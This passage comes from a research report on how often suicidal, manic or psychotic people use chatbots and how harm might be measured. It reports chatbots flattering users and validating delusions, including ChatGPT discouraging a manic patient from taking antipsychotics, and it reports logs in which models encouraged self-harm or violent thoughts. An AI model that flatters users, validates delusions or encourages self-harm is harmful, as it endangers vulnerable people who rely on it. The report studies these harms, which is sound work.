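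Some of the rise among young people from 13.1% to 19.2% may be due to the added word "stressed". The share of these users who asked at least once a month fell from 65.5% to 42.8%, so monthly users stayed at between 8% and 9% of all young people. The growth was entirely in people who ask less often.

The surveys don't show that chatbot users are mainly people without care, although people often turn to chatbots because they can't get a therapist. In the later youth survey, 27.7% of those who had recently spoken to a doctor about their mental health had asked a chatbot for advice, compared with about 17% of the rest. In Ueda and colleagues' sample, about 80% of those who used AI for mental health had seen a mental-health professional at some point, compared with 65% of the others. Of the users who had seen one, 28.4% thought they went less often since they had started using AI. These figures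 don't show how many users had looked for care and failed to find it, since someone who saw a therapist years ago may be on a waiting list now.

McBain and colleagues found that 63.3% of young people who had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice had told nobody, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. So a clinician who waits for patients to mention chatbot use will underestimate how common it is.

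### How many users a trial would exclude

The calculation of overall risk needs the share of users whom a typical trial would turn away, and none of these percentages measures that. OpenAI's 0.15% covers only users who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent within one week. The 18.2% from Ueda and colleagues is much broader, covering all respondents who had thought at least sometimes about killing themselves in the past year, whether or not they used AI.

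A rule that excludes anyone who scores above zero on item 9 of the PHQ-9 falls between the two. It would have excluded 13% of the first group in the Sona study by Glasner and colleagues, though these participants also came from online panels. The 5% assumed in the earlier worked example is therefore not excessive, and may well be too low for a strict rule.

An estimate of harm has to use the same group of people for both the share of users and the level of risk. Someone planning suicide this week is in far more danger than someone who had a passing thought of death last week. Combining a broad group's share with a narrow group's risk would therefore overestimate the harm, and doing the opposite would underestimate it.

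There is much less evidence on how many people with psychosis or mania use chatbots. Neither Ueda and colleagues nor McBain and colleagues asked about either condition, and a person in an acute episode is unlikely to fill in an online survey. Clinical records can identify such people, but only those who reach a clinic. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of the "AI psychosis" cases at one medical centre were in their first episode, but this figure doesn't measure how many people with psychosis use chatbots.

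### Whether high-risk people use chatbots more than others

ChatGPT could have a million suicidal users every week simply because so many people use it. To show that suicidal people are over-represented among its users, researchers have to compare their rate of use with that of other people in the same sample.

Several surveys have examined distress in general among chatbot users. According to Gawel, almost half of AI users with severe psychological distress use these tools for mental-health help, compared with nearly a third of all AI users. In *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*, those who used chatbots for this purpose had poorer mental health and quality of life. A chatbot offered for support will therefore attract people who are more distressed than the general public.

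Ueda and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on suicidal thoughts. They classed 99 people (5.5%) as heavy users, meaning they used AI for mental-health concerns every day, for at least 30 minutes on five or six days a week, or for at least an hour on three or four. The odds of heavy use were 2.42 times as high among people who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year as among others similar in age, income, symptoms and other factors (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 3.95), so chance is an unlikely explanation. People with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety were also more likely to use AI for support at all (odds ratio 1.71).

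By a rough conversion that ignores the adjustment for other characteristics, about 10% of the people with suicidal thoughts would be heavy users, compared with 4.5% of the others. People with suicidal thoughts would make up about a third of the heavy users but less than a fifth of the sample. A safeguard triggered only by very long or frequent use would still miss most people with suicidal thoughts, because about nine in ten of them would not be heavy users.

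Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, analyzed AI use for any purpose among 20,847 adults who answered an online survey in spring 2025. At least moderate depression was present in 32.0% of daily users and 25.9% of everyone else. After adjustment, daily users had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depression, and the odds ratio was highest, at 1.54, among people aged 45 to 64. Personal use was associated with more depressive symptoms, but use for work or school was not.

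The amount of use may not be the best measure, though. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, found that wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude. This is consistent with the result on suicidal thoughts, since a small group of very ill people can use a chatbot heavily even if hours of use are only weakly related to wellbeing across the whole sample.

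The evidence, which is self-reported and collected at a single point in time, supports a moderate over-representation of distressed and suicidal people, at least among those who use chatbots for support. This evidence includes no equivalent comparison for psychosis or mania. OpenAI's 0.07% figure can't provide one, because nobody knows what share of the general population shows comparable signs in their writing in a given week.

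### Whether people use chatbots more when they are worse

Whether a person uses chatbots more as their condition worsens also matters for safety, separately from whether high-risk people are over-represented among users. For example, someone who is acutely ill for four weeks of the year might use a chatbot for one hour a week when well and ten hours a week when ill. Those four weeks would be 8% of the year but contain 45% of their conversation time. A trial that enrolled this person while they were well would provide little evidence about almost half of their use.

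Surveys taken at a single point in time cannot detect such a pattern. Perlis and colleagues write that their results are equally consistent with AI use causing depressive symptoms, with depressive symptoms leading people to use AI more, and with neither. The same applies to the heavy users in Ueda and colleagues' sample. That survey asked about suicidal thoughts in the past year but AI use in a typical week, so its data cannot show whether the thoughts and the heavy use coincided.

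A study that follows people over time is better evidence. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a large one in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, apparently because people sought company or escape. This order fits the idea that distress leads people to use AI more. But dependence is not the same as hours of use, and the study wasn't only about generative AI. Nor does finding that depressed people become more dependent later show that a person uses a chatbot more in their worst weeks.

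Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety how likely they would be to seek help from various sources, including chatbots, if they had suicidal thoughts. This comes closer to measuring chatbot use in a crisis, but intentions can be a poor guide to what people then do. Use could also vary by condition, since a person in a manic episode may type all night while someone with very severe depression may stop typing altogether.

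Developers, who already have users' chat logs, could run a direct test by asking the same users about their symptoms every week and, with their consent, comparing the answers with the logs. They would need to keep contacting users who stop answering, since those may be the ones who have become worse.

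## Harm seen in use: case reports, health records and conversation logs

Usage counts show that many people in crisis talk to chatbots, but not what happens to them afterwards. Case reports, psychiatric records and conversation logs leave little doubt that chatbots have encouraged delusions and mishandled suicidal thoughts in real users. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens, or of how many of these people would have become just as ill without a chatbot.

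### Two well-documented cases

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who had worked as a public-health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), her parents knew that she was anxious, sleeping badly and later depressed, but they, her best friend and her therapist did not know that she was suicidal. Months after her death, the friend found a ChatGPT conversation of nearly 1,800 pages on Rottenberg's laptop. Rottenberg had confided in "Harry", a therapist persona.

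ChatGPT recommended 988, the US crisis line, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted it. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. That may be true, but the log can't establish it, because someone who hides suicidal thoughts from her therapist might have hidden them without a chatbot too.

Rottenberg's parents chose not to sue, but other families have. In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included addiction, delusions and suicide. Such claims go further than the chat records behind them. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) lists publicly reported cases, including that of a user who confided in "Hero", a Character.AI chatbot. The chat logs show that the user repeatedly expressed suicidal thoughts, but they can't alone settle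 the lawsuit's claim that the chatbot deepened the user's distress and replaced support from people. A complaint also quotes the exchanges that help the plaintiff, which may not be typical of the whole conversation.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) is the best clinical account of delusions involving a chatbot. A man in his 30s with no psychiatric history took a large dose of psilocybin mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, at a recreational event. He then slept about five hours in six nights and talked at length with ChatGPT about what he took to be a spiritual awakening. His partner and a friend brought him to an emergency department, where he refused an antipsychotic, partly because of the chatbot's advice. Doctors detained him under mental-health law.

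In a transcript the man later shared, ChatGPT told him that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment", played down the possibility that he was manic and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic. It also advised him to sleep and not to quit his job without a plan. His hospital care plan included the rule "no ChatGPT", and he recovered over the following weeks.

Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution by the chatbot speculative. The man's recovery doesn't show which was responsible, because he had also stopped taking drugs and started sleeping again. His refusal of treatment is the harm most clearly linked to the chatbot, since he gave its advice as a reason. But he refused the same medicine later, while his care plan still restricted chatbot use, so he might have refused it the first time without the chatbot's advice.

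### What psychiatric records contain

A case report can show that a harm occurs, but researchers need a defined group of people to find out how often. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a study in which Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group in Denmark searched the health records of nearly 54,000 patients in one region's psychiatric services. The group looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings in notes from September 2022 to June 2025, and found them in the notes of 126 patients.

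Two researchers judged that the notes of 38 patients were compatible with harm from chatbot use. The main problem was delusions in 11 of them, suicidality or self-harm in six and an eating disorder in five. The notes also described 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

The 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, but this is not the rate of harm, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. Only 126 patients (0.2%) had notes that mentioned one, which must be far below the share who used them. Clinicians are also more likely to write about a chatbot when something has gone wrong, so the share of harmful cases among the 126 (30%) is probably higher than among chatbot users in general.

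Another Danish case shows how records miss chatbot use. A man in his twenties, with no history of mental illness and no drug use, became manic with grandiose delusions during eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use. He mentioned the chatbot in the emergency department, but nobody asked him about it further. His psychiatrist read the log only about six months later, after the man had contacted a journalist. The man and his psychiatrist now believe that the chatbot helped cause the episode. They may be right, although he was also under severe strain, and first manic episodes often occur at his age without any chatbot use.

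Østergaard says the recorded cases are only a small part of the total. He also argues that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Treating them as risky is a sensible precaution, but his study had no comparison group and, as Aarhus University acknowledges, doesn't document a causal link.

The largest search so far, from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, is *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026). It covered the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental-health care between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers found 73 patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way, and sorted them into three groups.

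| | Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | Neutral chatbot use, such as finding recipes | Delusions about AI, no recorded chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 17 | 28 |
| Median age | 27.5 | 29 | 36.5 |
| In their first psychotic episode | 61% | 18% | 29% |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 57% | 82% | 79% |

Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. This is plausible, but the way clinicians take notes could produce the same pattern. At a first assessment, clinicians look for anything that might explain the symptoms, so they may record a disturbing conversation with a chatbot. Ordinary uses, such as asking a chatbot for recipes, are more likely to come up with patients they have known for years.

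The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases. It seemed to have set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. These judgements are based on clinicians' notes, without chat logs, and nobody has validated the rating system. All three groups consisted of people with psychosis, so the study can't show whether chatbot users are more likely than others to become psychotic.

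The 28 patients are 0.013% of everyone who received mental-health care over more than three years. This share is not comparable with OpenAI's estimates for psychosis and mania (0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages), although Bergson and colleagues write that the figures converge.

Of the 28 cases, 24 came after GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users, was released in May 2024. This is weak evidence against the model, because more than half of the study period fell after its release and far more people were using chatbots by then.

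Researchers would miss fewer cases if they asked every patient about chatbot use. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports data collected this way from consecutive patients at a German outpatient clinic over six months.

### Reports from people who believe they were harmed

The Human Line Project, a support group, collects reports from people who believe that a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of these reports, 95 of them first-hand and 90 from relatives, partners, friends or others. Clinicians found descriptions of delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Common outcomes were isolation (57%), the breakdown of a relationship (33%) and the loss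 of a job (17%). Four reports described a death by suicide.

These percentages come from people who chose to report harm, so they can't be applied to chatbot users in general. Morrin and colleagues state that the study measures neither prevalence nor cause. The questions also shaped the answers, since the form for relatives and friends asked directly whether the person had become isolated and whether they had described the AI as conscious. Isolation was the most common outcome, and belief that the AI was conscious was the most common delusional theme.

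The reports are also weak evidence of whether these people were previously healthy. Overall, 32% mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but the share was 55% among first-hand reports and 9% among the others, for which the form had no question about earlier illness. Raters suspected a first episode of a new illness in 45% of the reports, but their agreement was low (0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

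### What the conversations contain

Chat logs do not depend on memory. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, some of them through the Human Line Project. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. A language model labelled every message. The researchers checked a sample and read every message labelled as suicidal or violent.

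The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56% of these cases, and it encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10%. At most 19 users sent the 69 messages, so these percentages reflect the experience of very few people. The researchers probably missed some messages because they set a strict threshold for the label.

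Users also expressed thoughts of violence against others in 82 messages. According to the study's introduction and chart, the chatbot encouraged these thoughts in a third of cases. One passage gives 17% instead, which seems to be the share in which it discouraged violence.

The researchers included only logs that showed signs of delusion. They had none from similar users who stayed well, so it is hard to tell which features of the conversations are dangerous. For example, the chatbot rephrased and built on what the user had said in 36% of its messages, but it may do that just as often with people planning a holiday. Conversations also went on for more than twice as long after a message of romantic interest. Such messages might keep people talking, or people already deeply involved might send more of them.

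*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) tries to measure who influences whom. It compares a statistical model in which only the user influences the chatbot with one in which each influences the other. The two-way model fits the conversations significantly better, which supports the idea that users and chatbots reinforce each other's statements. But both sides of a conversation can also become more extreme because the user is becoming more manic over a sleepless night. The analysis also can't show whether the user would have become delusional without a chatbot.

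Logs from real users can make tests of newer chatbots more realistic. *DelusionEval* (2026) turns the transcripts of 18 affected users into 677 conversation histories and tests how current models continue them. The models still showed behaviours typical of delusional spirals. But the users were replying to an older chatbot, so the newer models were continuing conversations that might never have developed with them.

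### Reported benefits

Benefits are harder to see in such data, since hospital records don't show suicide attempts that were prevented. The best-known evidence of benefit comes from a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. Elbarbary and colleagues include the survey in their review. Three percent of the students, or about 30 people, said the app had halted their suicidal thoughts. These reports deserve about as much weight as reports of harm, because they also lack a comparison group, and suicidal thoughts often pass on their own.

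In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 US adults who had recent mental-health problems and had used AI for emotional support. They asked each person about both benefits and harms. About half reported suicidal thoughts in the past year. Three quarters of the participants found the conversations helpful often or very often, and only 3% found them harmful that often.

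Survey participants with and without suicidal thoughts reported similar benefits from chatbots, but those with suicidal thoughts reported more harm. Participants were asked whether a chatbot had ever normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief. Of those without active suicidal thoughts, 44% reported at least one of these, compared with 67% of those with active suicidal thoughts and 19 of the 21 who had been psychiatric inpatients in the past year. Heavier users were no more likely to report such behaviour, so heavier use alone does not seem to explain the extra harm.

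Averages for a whole sample can therefore look good even when the people at highest risk have a worse experience. The survey can't show why. Chatbots may respond worse to what very ill people write, or very ill people may judge the same reply more harshly. The survey also could not include anyone who had died, and people in an acute crisis probably did not take part.

### How little is known about frequency

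*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covers 119 papers and lists 22 kinds of harm, from psychosis and suicidality to an oversupply of chatbots. All 22 are concerns raised in 32 conceptual papers, which discuss what could go wrong without collecting data. Diel and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear how often these harms occur and how badly they affect users.

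Another 29 papers studied the use of chatbots for mental-health support. Of these, 18 tested replies to invented questions or cases, and only two studied conversations between patients and chatbots. The evidence on "AI psychosis" was even more limited, with six conceptual papers and one simulation. None of those seven used health records or real conversation logs, so studies that do are an advance, even though they lack comparison groups.

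### Whether the illness or the chatbot use comes first

People may turn to a chatbot because they are getting worse. Someone who is becoming manic sleeps less and wants to talk, and a chatbot is available all night. A suicidal person may withdraw from friends and confide in a chatbot instead. In both cases, heavy use comes before the crisis even if it doesn't cause it. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and notes that lost sleep, withdrawal and compulsive use may come before the marked decline. These changes could be effects of the chatbot, early symptoms of the illness or both.

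Some deaths will follow chatbot use by coincidence. Elbarbary and colleagues cite a US suicide rate of 14.2 per 100,000 people a year. If 100 million Americans used a chatbot every week and had that average risk, about 270 of them would die by suicide in a typical week even if chatbots had no effect. Many of their chat logs would contain distressing conversations.

Studies that follow people over time have mixed results. Depression and anxiety can predict later dependence on AI, but in a study of 3,843 adolescents reviewed by Diel and colleagues, dependence did not predict later depression or anxiety. A pooled analysis of 21 papers in the same review found that loneliness and chatbot use each predicted the other. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of AI companions to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being.

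Observed use can be misleading evidence of harm. Diel and colleagues report that in a randomised trial with 981 participants, the assigned conditions had no significant effect, but participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Researchers who had only observed the same people would have found only the second result and might have blamed the chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial, in which 183 people chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or social health.

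These trials are evidence against a large average effect over a few weeks. They can't rule out serious harm to a small number of people with emerging psychosis, whose outcomes would barely change the average.

### Comparing a person's own periods of use and non-use

Researchers can compare each person's weeks of heavy chatbot use with that same person's other weeks. Suppose 100 people were each admitted to hospital once in a year and each used a chatbot heavily for ten weeks of that year. If heavy use and admission were unrelated, about 19 of the admissions would fall in the weeks of heavy use. If 40 did, the weekly admission rate would be 2.8 times as high in those weeks as in the others.

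This design needs accurate dates for both use and admissions. It removes the influence of everything that stays the same over the year, such as a person's genes, childhood or long-term diagnosis. But it assumes that nothing else affecting the risk changes along with use, and a worsening illness does change with it. Weekly data on sleep and symptoms could show whether people got worse before their use increased. Suicide deaths are also a problem, because a person who has died has no later period of non-use.

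An outage is more informative than a break the user chose, because it interrupts use for reasons unrelated to the user's health. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) analyses how users of several AI companion platforms responded to disruptions. But such studies measure the effect of suddenly losing a chatbot, which may differ from the effect of never having had one. Diel and colleagues cite interviews in which users described the shutdown of the companion app Soulmate as something like the death of a loved one. Increased distress during an outage therefore wouldn't prove that the chatbot had been good for its users.

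### Releasing a safety feature in stages

A company could introduce a new safeguard in one region in March and in another in September. Suppose that crises per 100,000 users then fell from 50 to 40 in the first region and from 50 to 47 in the second, which didn't yet have the safeguard. The best estimate of the safeguard's effect would be seven fewer crises per 100,000 users, because the first region would probably have had three fewer without it.

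This calculation assumes that the two regions would otherwise have followed the same trend and that nothing else changed in only one of them. It also assumes that the safeguard doesn't affect how likely a crisis is to be recorded. If the new version urges people to see a doctor, hospitals may record more crises just because more people ask for help. Randomly choosing the order in which regions get the new version would make the comparison fairer, especially with many regions.

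In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and it also let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier chats. Morrin and colleagues found that the harms in their reports began mostly between April and September 2025. Either change could have contributed, as could the growing number of users, but their effects are hard to separate because they overlapped. Recall may also have affected the pattern, since the Human Line Project began collecting these reports in August 2025, when events from that summer were fresh in people's minds.

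### Randomly assigning safeguards in a live product

A company could instead randomly assign individual users to one of two safeguards. This deals with reverse causation, because how ill a person is doesn't affect which safeguard they get. The comparison would show which safeguard works better, but not whether the chatbot does more good than harm.

Almost 90% of participants in the study by Varadarajan and colleagues had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support, but this had no detectable link with whether they contacted a professional. When chatbots suggested a friend or relative, the odds that people contacted someone they trusted were twice as high. That could be because the advice works, or because people who have close friends mention them to the chatbot. A randomised comparison could show which explanation is right.

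Comparing two versions of a chatbot would be easier to justify ethically than withholding help, as long as both were at least as safe as the existing version and experts did not know which was better. Users disagree about how a chatbot should respond to someone who discloses suicidal thoughts. When Varadarajan and colleagues asked them to rank six options, 22% ranked an immediate connection to a human first and 25% ranked it last.

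Only large companies could easily find enough at-risk users to detect a fall in suicide attempts. If 2% of these users attempted suicide during the study, researchers would need roughly 10,800 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1.5%. ChatGPT has more than enough such users, but it would be difficult to learn what happened to them afterwards. Clicks on a helpline number are easy to measure but are a poor substitute for data on suicide attempts.

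### Linking conversations to health records

Health records contain diagnoses, admissions and deaths but little about chatbots, while chat logs rarely show what happened after the last message. With consent, researchers could link the two and compare the logs of people admitted with psychosis to those of similar users who were not admitted. This would supply the comparison group Moore and colleagues lacked. Researchers could also check whether the chatbot endorsed a delusion before or after the person first showed signs of illness.

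Linking conversation logs to health records would require dates, a reliable way to match accounts to patients, and logs from every chatbot a person used. The results would apply to other users only if those who consented were similar to those who refused. Health records also miss crises for which nobody sought care. Even with complete data, any comparison would have to account for how ill people were before they started using the chatbot heavily.

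None of these sources describes a completed study that compared the same people across different periods of use, randomised safeguards in a live product, or linked conversation logs to health records to measure psychiatric crises.

### Consent and privacy

When acute psychosis or mania prevents valid consent, researchers can ask for it after the person recovers. The man in Shah and Morrin's case shared his transcript and contributed his own account. But asking after recovery leaves out people who died or did not recover. Researchers could instead ask a broad group of users for consent while they are well, and let them withdraw at any time. This would also produce logs from people who never have a crisis.

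The record studies did not ask patients for consent. An ethics board at Vanderbilt waived it because the data already existed, and the Danish group had legal approval to go without it. In return, the Danish researchers could not describe individual cases or report exact numbers below five. These limits protect patients but keep other researchers from checking the Danish group's judgements.

Chat logs are harder to anonymise than a list of diagnoses because people write about their jobs and about family and friends who have not consented. The Human Line Project removed identifiers before passing on logs and reports. Morrin and colleagues withhold the free-text answers and share coded data only under an agreement. Moore and colleagues want companies to give independent researchers anonymised data on harmful events and borderline cases through secure repositories. Researchers could then run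 their analyses there without taking copies of the conversations.

Even strong protection may not reassure everyone. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21% said they turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One woman, who cared for her husband with Alzheimer's disease, feared that nobody would look after him if she were admitted to hospital. Before agreeing to a study, people like her would need to know who can read their conversations and whether anyone will step in if they write that they want to die.

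## What evidence to require when high-risk users cannot be tested

Regulators can't wait for the missing studies, because high-risk users already have access to chatbots. They have to decide what a company must show before release, what it must measure afterwards, and what it may claim about people it has never tested. So far, they have mostly published questions about these issues rather than rules.

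### What the FDA's advisers asked for

The FDA treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. According to the FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), companies sell most mental-health apps as wellness products, which the agency does not review. A company that offers a chatbot to treat depression therefore faces far stricter rules than one that offers a nearly identical chatbot for stress, although a suicidal person could use either. As of November 2026, the FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental-health care, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a briefing from GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

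In November 2025, a committee of outside experts advised the FDA on a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who are not in therapy. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the chair excluded widely available AI tools from the discussion at the start, so the advice does not cover the chatbots that most people use.

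The advisers wanted much of what existing chatbot trials lack: few exclusion criteria, a better comparison than a waiting list, and figures on how often the product misses a safety event. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), participants should reflect patients in real-world settings, and testing should proceed in steps, starting with clinicians overseeing the chatbot.

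The same advisers were more comfortable with such a product for mild symptoms than for moderate to severe depression. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that they hesitated to recommend it for people at risk of suicide without a clinician's oversight. The two positions are compatible because a closely supervised trial can include people outside the product's initial market. But a company that acts only on the second will exclude high-risk people from both the trial and the market, and nobody will learn whether the restriction was necessary.

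### Less certainty before release, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, in August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. It leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas in it.

The paper considers testing a device's competence in two stages, somewhat as medicine tests doctors. The first would use benchmarks to test knowledge, communication and safety, and the second would confirm competence in clinical conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the options for the second stage, from replaying old patient inputs to running a new clinical study. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026),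 an article by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, points out that replaying old inputs doesn't work for a chatbot, because each reply changes what the user says next.

The paper also asks whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty about a device at release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. This is reasonable if monitoring can resolve the uncertainty. For example, a company can learn from a few months of use how many alerts its clinicians will have to handle. Monitoring is much less likely to reveal that a chatbot worsened a delusion in someone who then stopped using it and never saw a doctor. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen told the advisers that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later.

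The FDA is already making this trade on a small scale. Under its TEMPO pilot, announced in December 2025, up to 40 manufacturers can sell devices without prior authorisation while they collect data on real use. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for these uses. Mondaq's *FDA Drives Digital Health Forward With Pilot Program for Chronic Condition Devices* reports that companies can also ask the FDA not to enforce its rules on research consent and ethics review. Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* explains that, in return, patients must give "enhanced consent" after learning that the device is part of the pilot.

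One participant is Limbic, whose product Unpacked phones Medicare patients with depression or anxiety and delivers CBT in an AI voice. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot* reports that clinicians review the sessions, get real-time safety alerts and can take over. Innolitics says Unpacked is not meant for people with suicidal ideation or psychotic disorders, and expects Limbic to start with lower-risk patients and expand later.

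Excluding suicidal and psychotic patients from the pilot protects them, but it also limits what the company can learn from it. If the exclusions work, the data will include almost none of these patients, and the monitoring that was supposed to fill the gap in the trials will have the same gap. The company would then have no more evidence for expanding to high-risk patients than it had at the start.

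### Rules that already bind companies

US states have moved faster than the federal government. By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026) by JCOTS, a Virginia legislative commission. California's law took effect in January 2026, and Oregon's and Washington's take effect in January 2027. All three require companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to refer users in crisis to help, according to Spencer Fane's *Hey Human, Don't Forget I'm Not a Human*. They also let people sue. In Oregon, damages are $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

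These laws apply to products that the FDA does not review, whether or not anyone has run a trial. But their crisis rules focus on suicide and self-harm, and a user who doesn't mention either could still show signs of mania or psychosis that the rules miss. For example, he might write that he hasn't slept for four days because he is rewriting the laws of physics.

The laws also require annual public reports on crisis referrals. These reports can show that a safeguard is active, but not whether it helps. If referrals double, the software may have become better at recognising crises, more suicidal people may have started using the chatbot, or the chatbot may be making people worse. A more useful report would add the number of users, an estimate of missed crises and what is known about how people fared after a referral.

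The JCOTS report argues that policy should not separate companion chatbots from general-purpose ones that people use for company, because the risks come from the same technology and design. Many of the best-documented cases of harm to high-risk users involve ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, which supports this view.

Britain is still experimenting with how to evaluate AI for mental health. On 23 November 2026, its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, and NICE, which evaluates treatments for the health service, opened a "sandbox" in which they will work on this with developers. The sandbox does not itself set a standard of evidence. The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) notes that some chatbots may count as medical devices and others may not, so the British regulators face the same boundary problem as the FDA.

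### What developers' own tests can contribute

Until regulators set a standard, they and the public depend largely on what developers choose to publish. The JCOTS report finds that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing and incident reporting.

Limbic has published more than most. Its 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, which Innolitics describes in detail, tested parts of the system separately and then the whole.

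| What Limbic tested | Test material | Clinicians' role | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising users' messages about suicide or harm to others | 2,626 messages | Few details published | F1 = 0.69 |
| Catching replies that are harmful or break device rules | 1,400 replies | Few details published | F1 = 0.73 |
| Quality of one therapy session | 227 volunteers who did not report a risk of self-harm | 22 therapists rated transcripts without knowing who or what had led the session | 4.5 with Limbic's added software, 3.2 for language models alone |

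Limbic's system scored better than licensed human therapists, but the ratings measured how well transcripts followed cognitive behavioral therapy, and the volunteers were at low risk. The study can't show how the system would respond to someone who is planning suicide.

The first row concerns suicide directly, but its F1 score of 0.69 is hard to interpret because F1 combines the software's sensitivity with the share of its alarms that are correct. The score could mean that the software catches every risky message but only 53% of its alarms are correct, which would be tolerable in a service with enough clinicians. It could also mean that every alarm is correct but the software misses 47% of risky messages, which would be dangerous. A developer should therefore publish sensitivity and the share of correct alarms separately, as the FDA's advisers implied when they asked for false-negative rates.

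Limbic also analysed 19,674 real conversations with its products. Another language model rated the quality of therapy in them, and experts scored 128 transcripts as a check. This is a practical way to monitor many conversations, but a high average score for CBT technique is little evidence of how the products handled the few conversations in which someone was in danger.

Developers of general-purpose models publish safety results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. For high-risk users, these results are informative only if the card explains where the test conversations came from, what clinicians did, how the developer scored the replies and how the model did on each condition. Separate results for each condition are especially important because an average can hide poor performance on one of them. If a model replies well in 98% of 900 conversations about suicide and 70%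 of 100 conversations with a manic user, its overall score is about 95%.

Clinicians disagree about which replies are desirable, and this also limits what we can conclude from these scores. A difference of two or three points between two models may depend more on who wrote the scoring guide than on which model is safer.

### Screening people out and warning them

Companies and regulators can choose from five main policies: turning high-risk users away, warning them that the product is unproven for them, releasing it in stages, requiring human help in a crisis, or keeping access open. They can combine most of these.

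The argument for turning high-risk users away is that a product should serve the people it has been tested on. A purpose-built chatbot can ask about suicidal thoughts and diagnoses at sign-up, and a supervised service such as Limbic's can have a clinician check. But screening depends on honest answers, and people may hide suicidal thoughts to get access, as some do to get into trials. Screening for diagnoses also misses a person in a first manic episode, who has none to report.

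Even when screening turns away most high-risk users, those who remain can account for most of the serious harm among a product's users. In the earlier example of a million users, 1,000 of the 50,000 high-risk users and 95 of the other 950,000 came to serious harm. If screening turned away 60% of the high-risk users and nobody else, the 20,000 who remained would account for 400 of the 495 cases left. The company's figures would no longer include the other 600 cases, but unless the people turned away found better help elsewhere, the screen would have improved the product's safety record without making them any safer.

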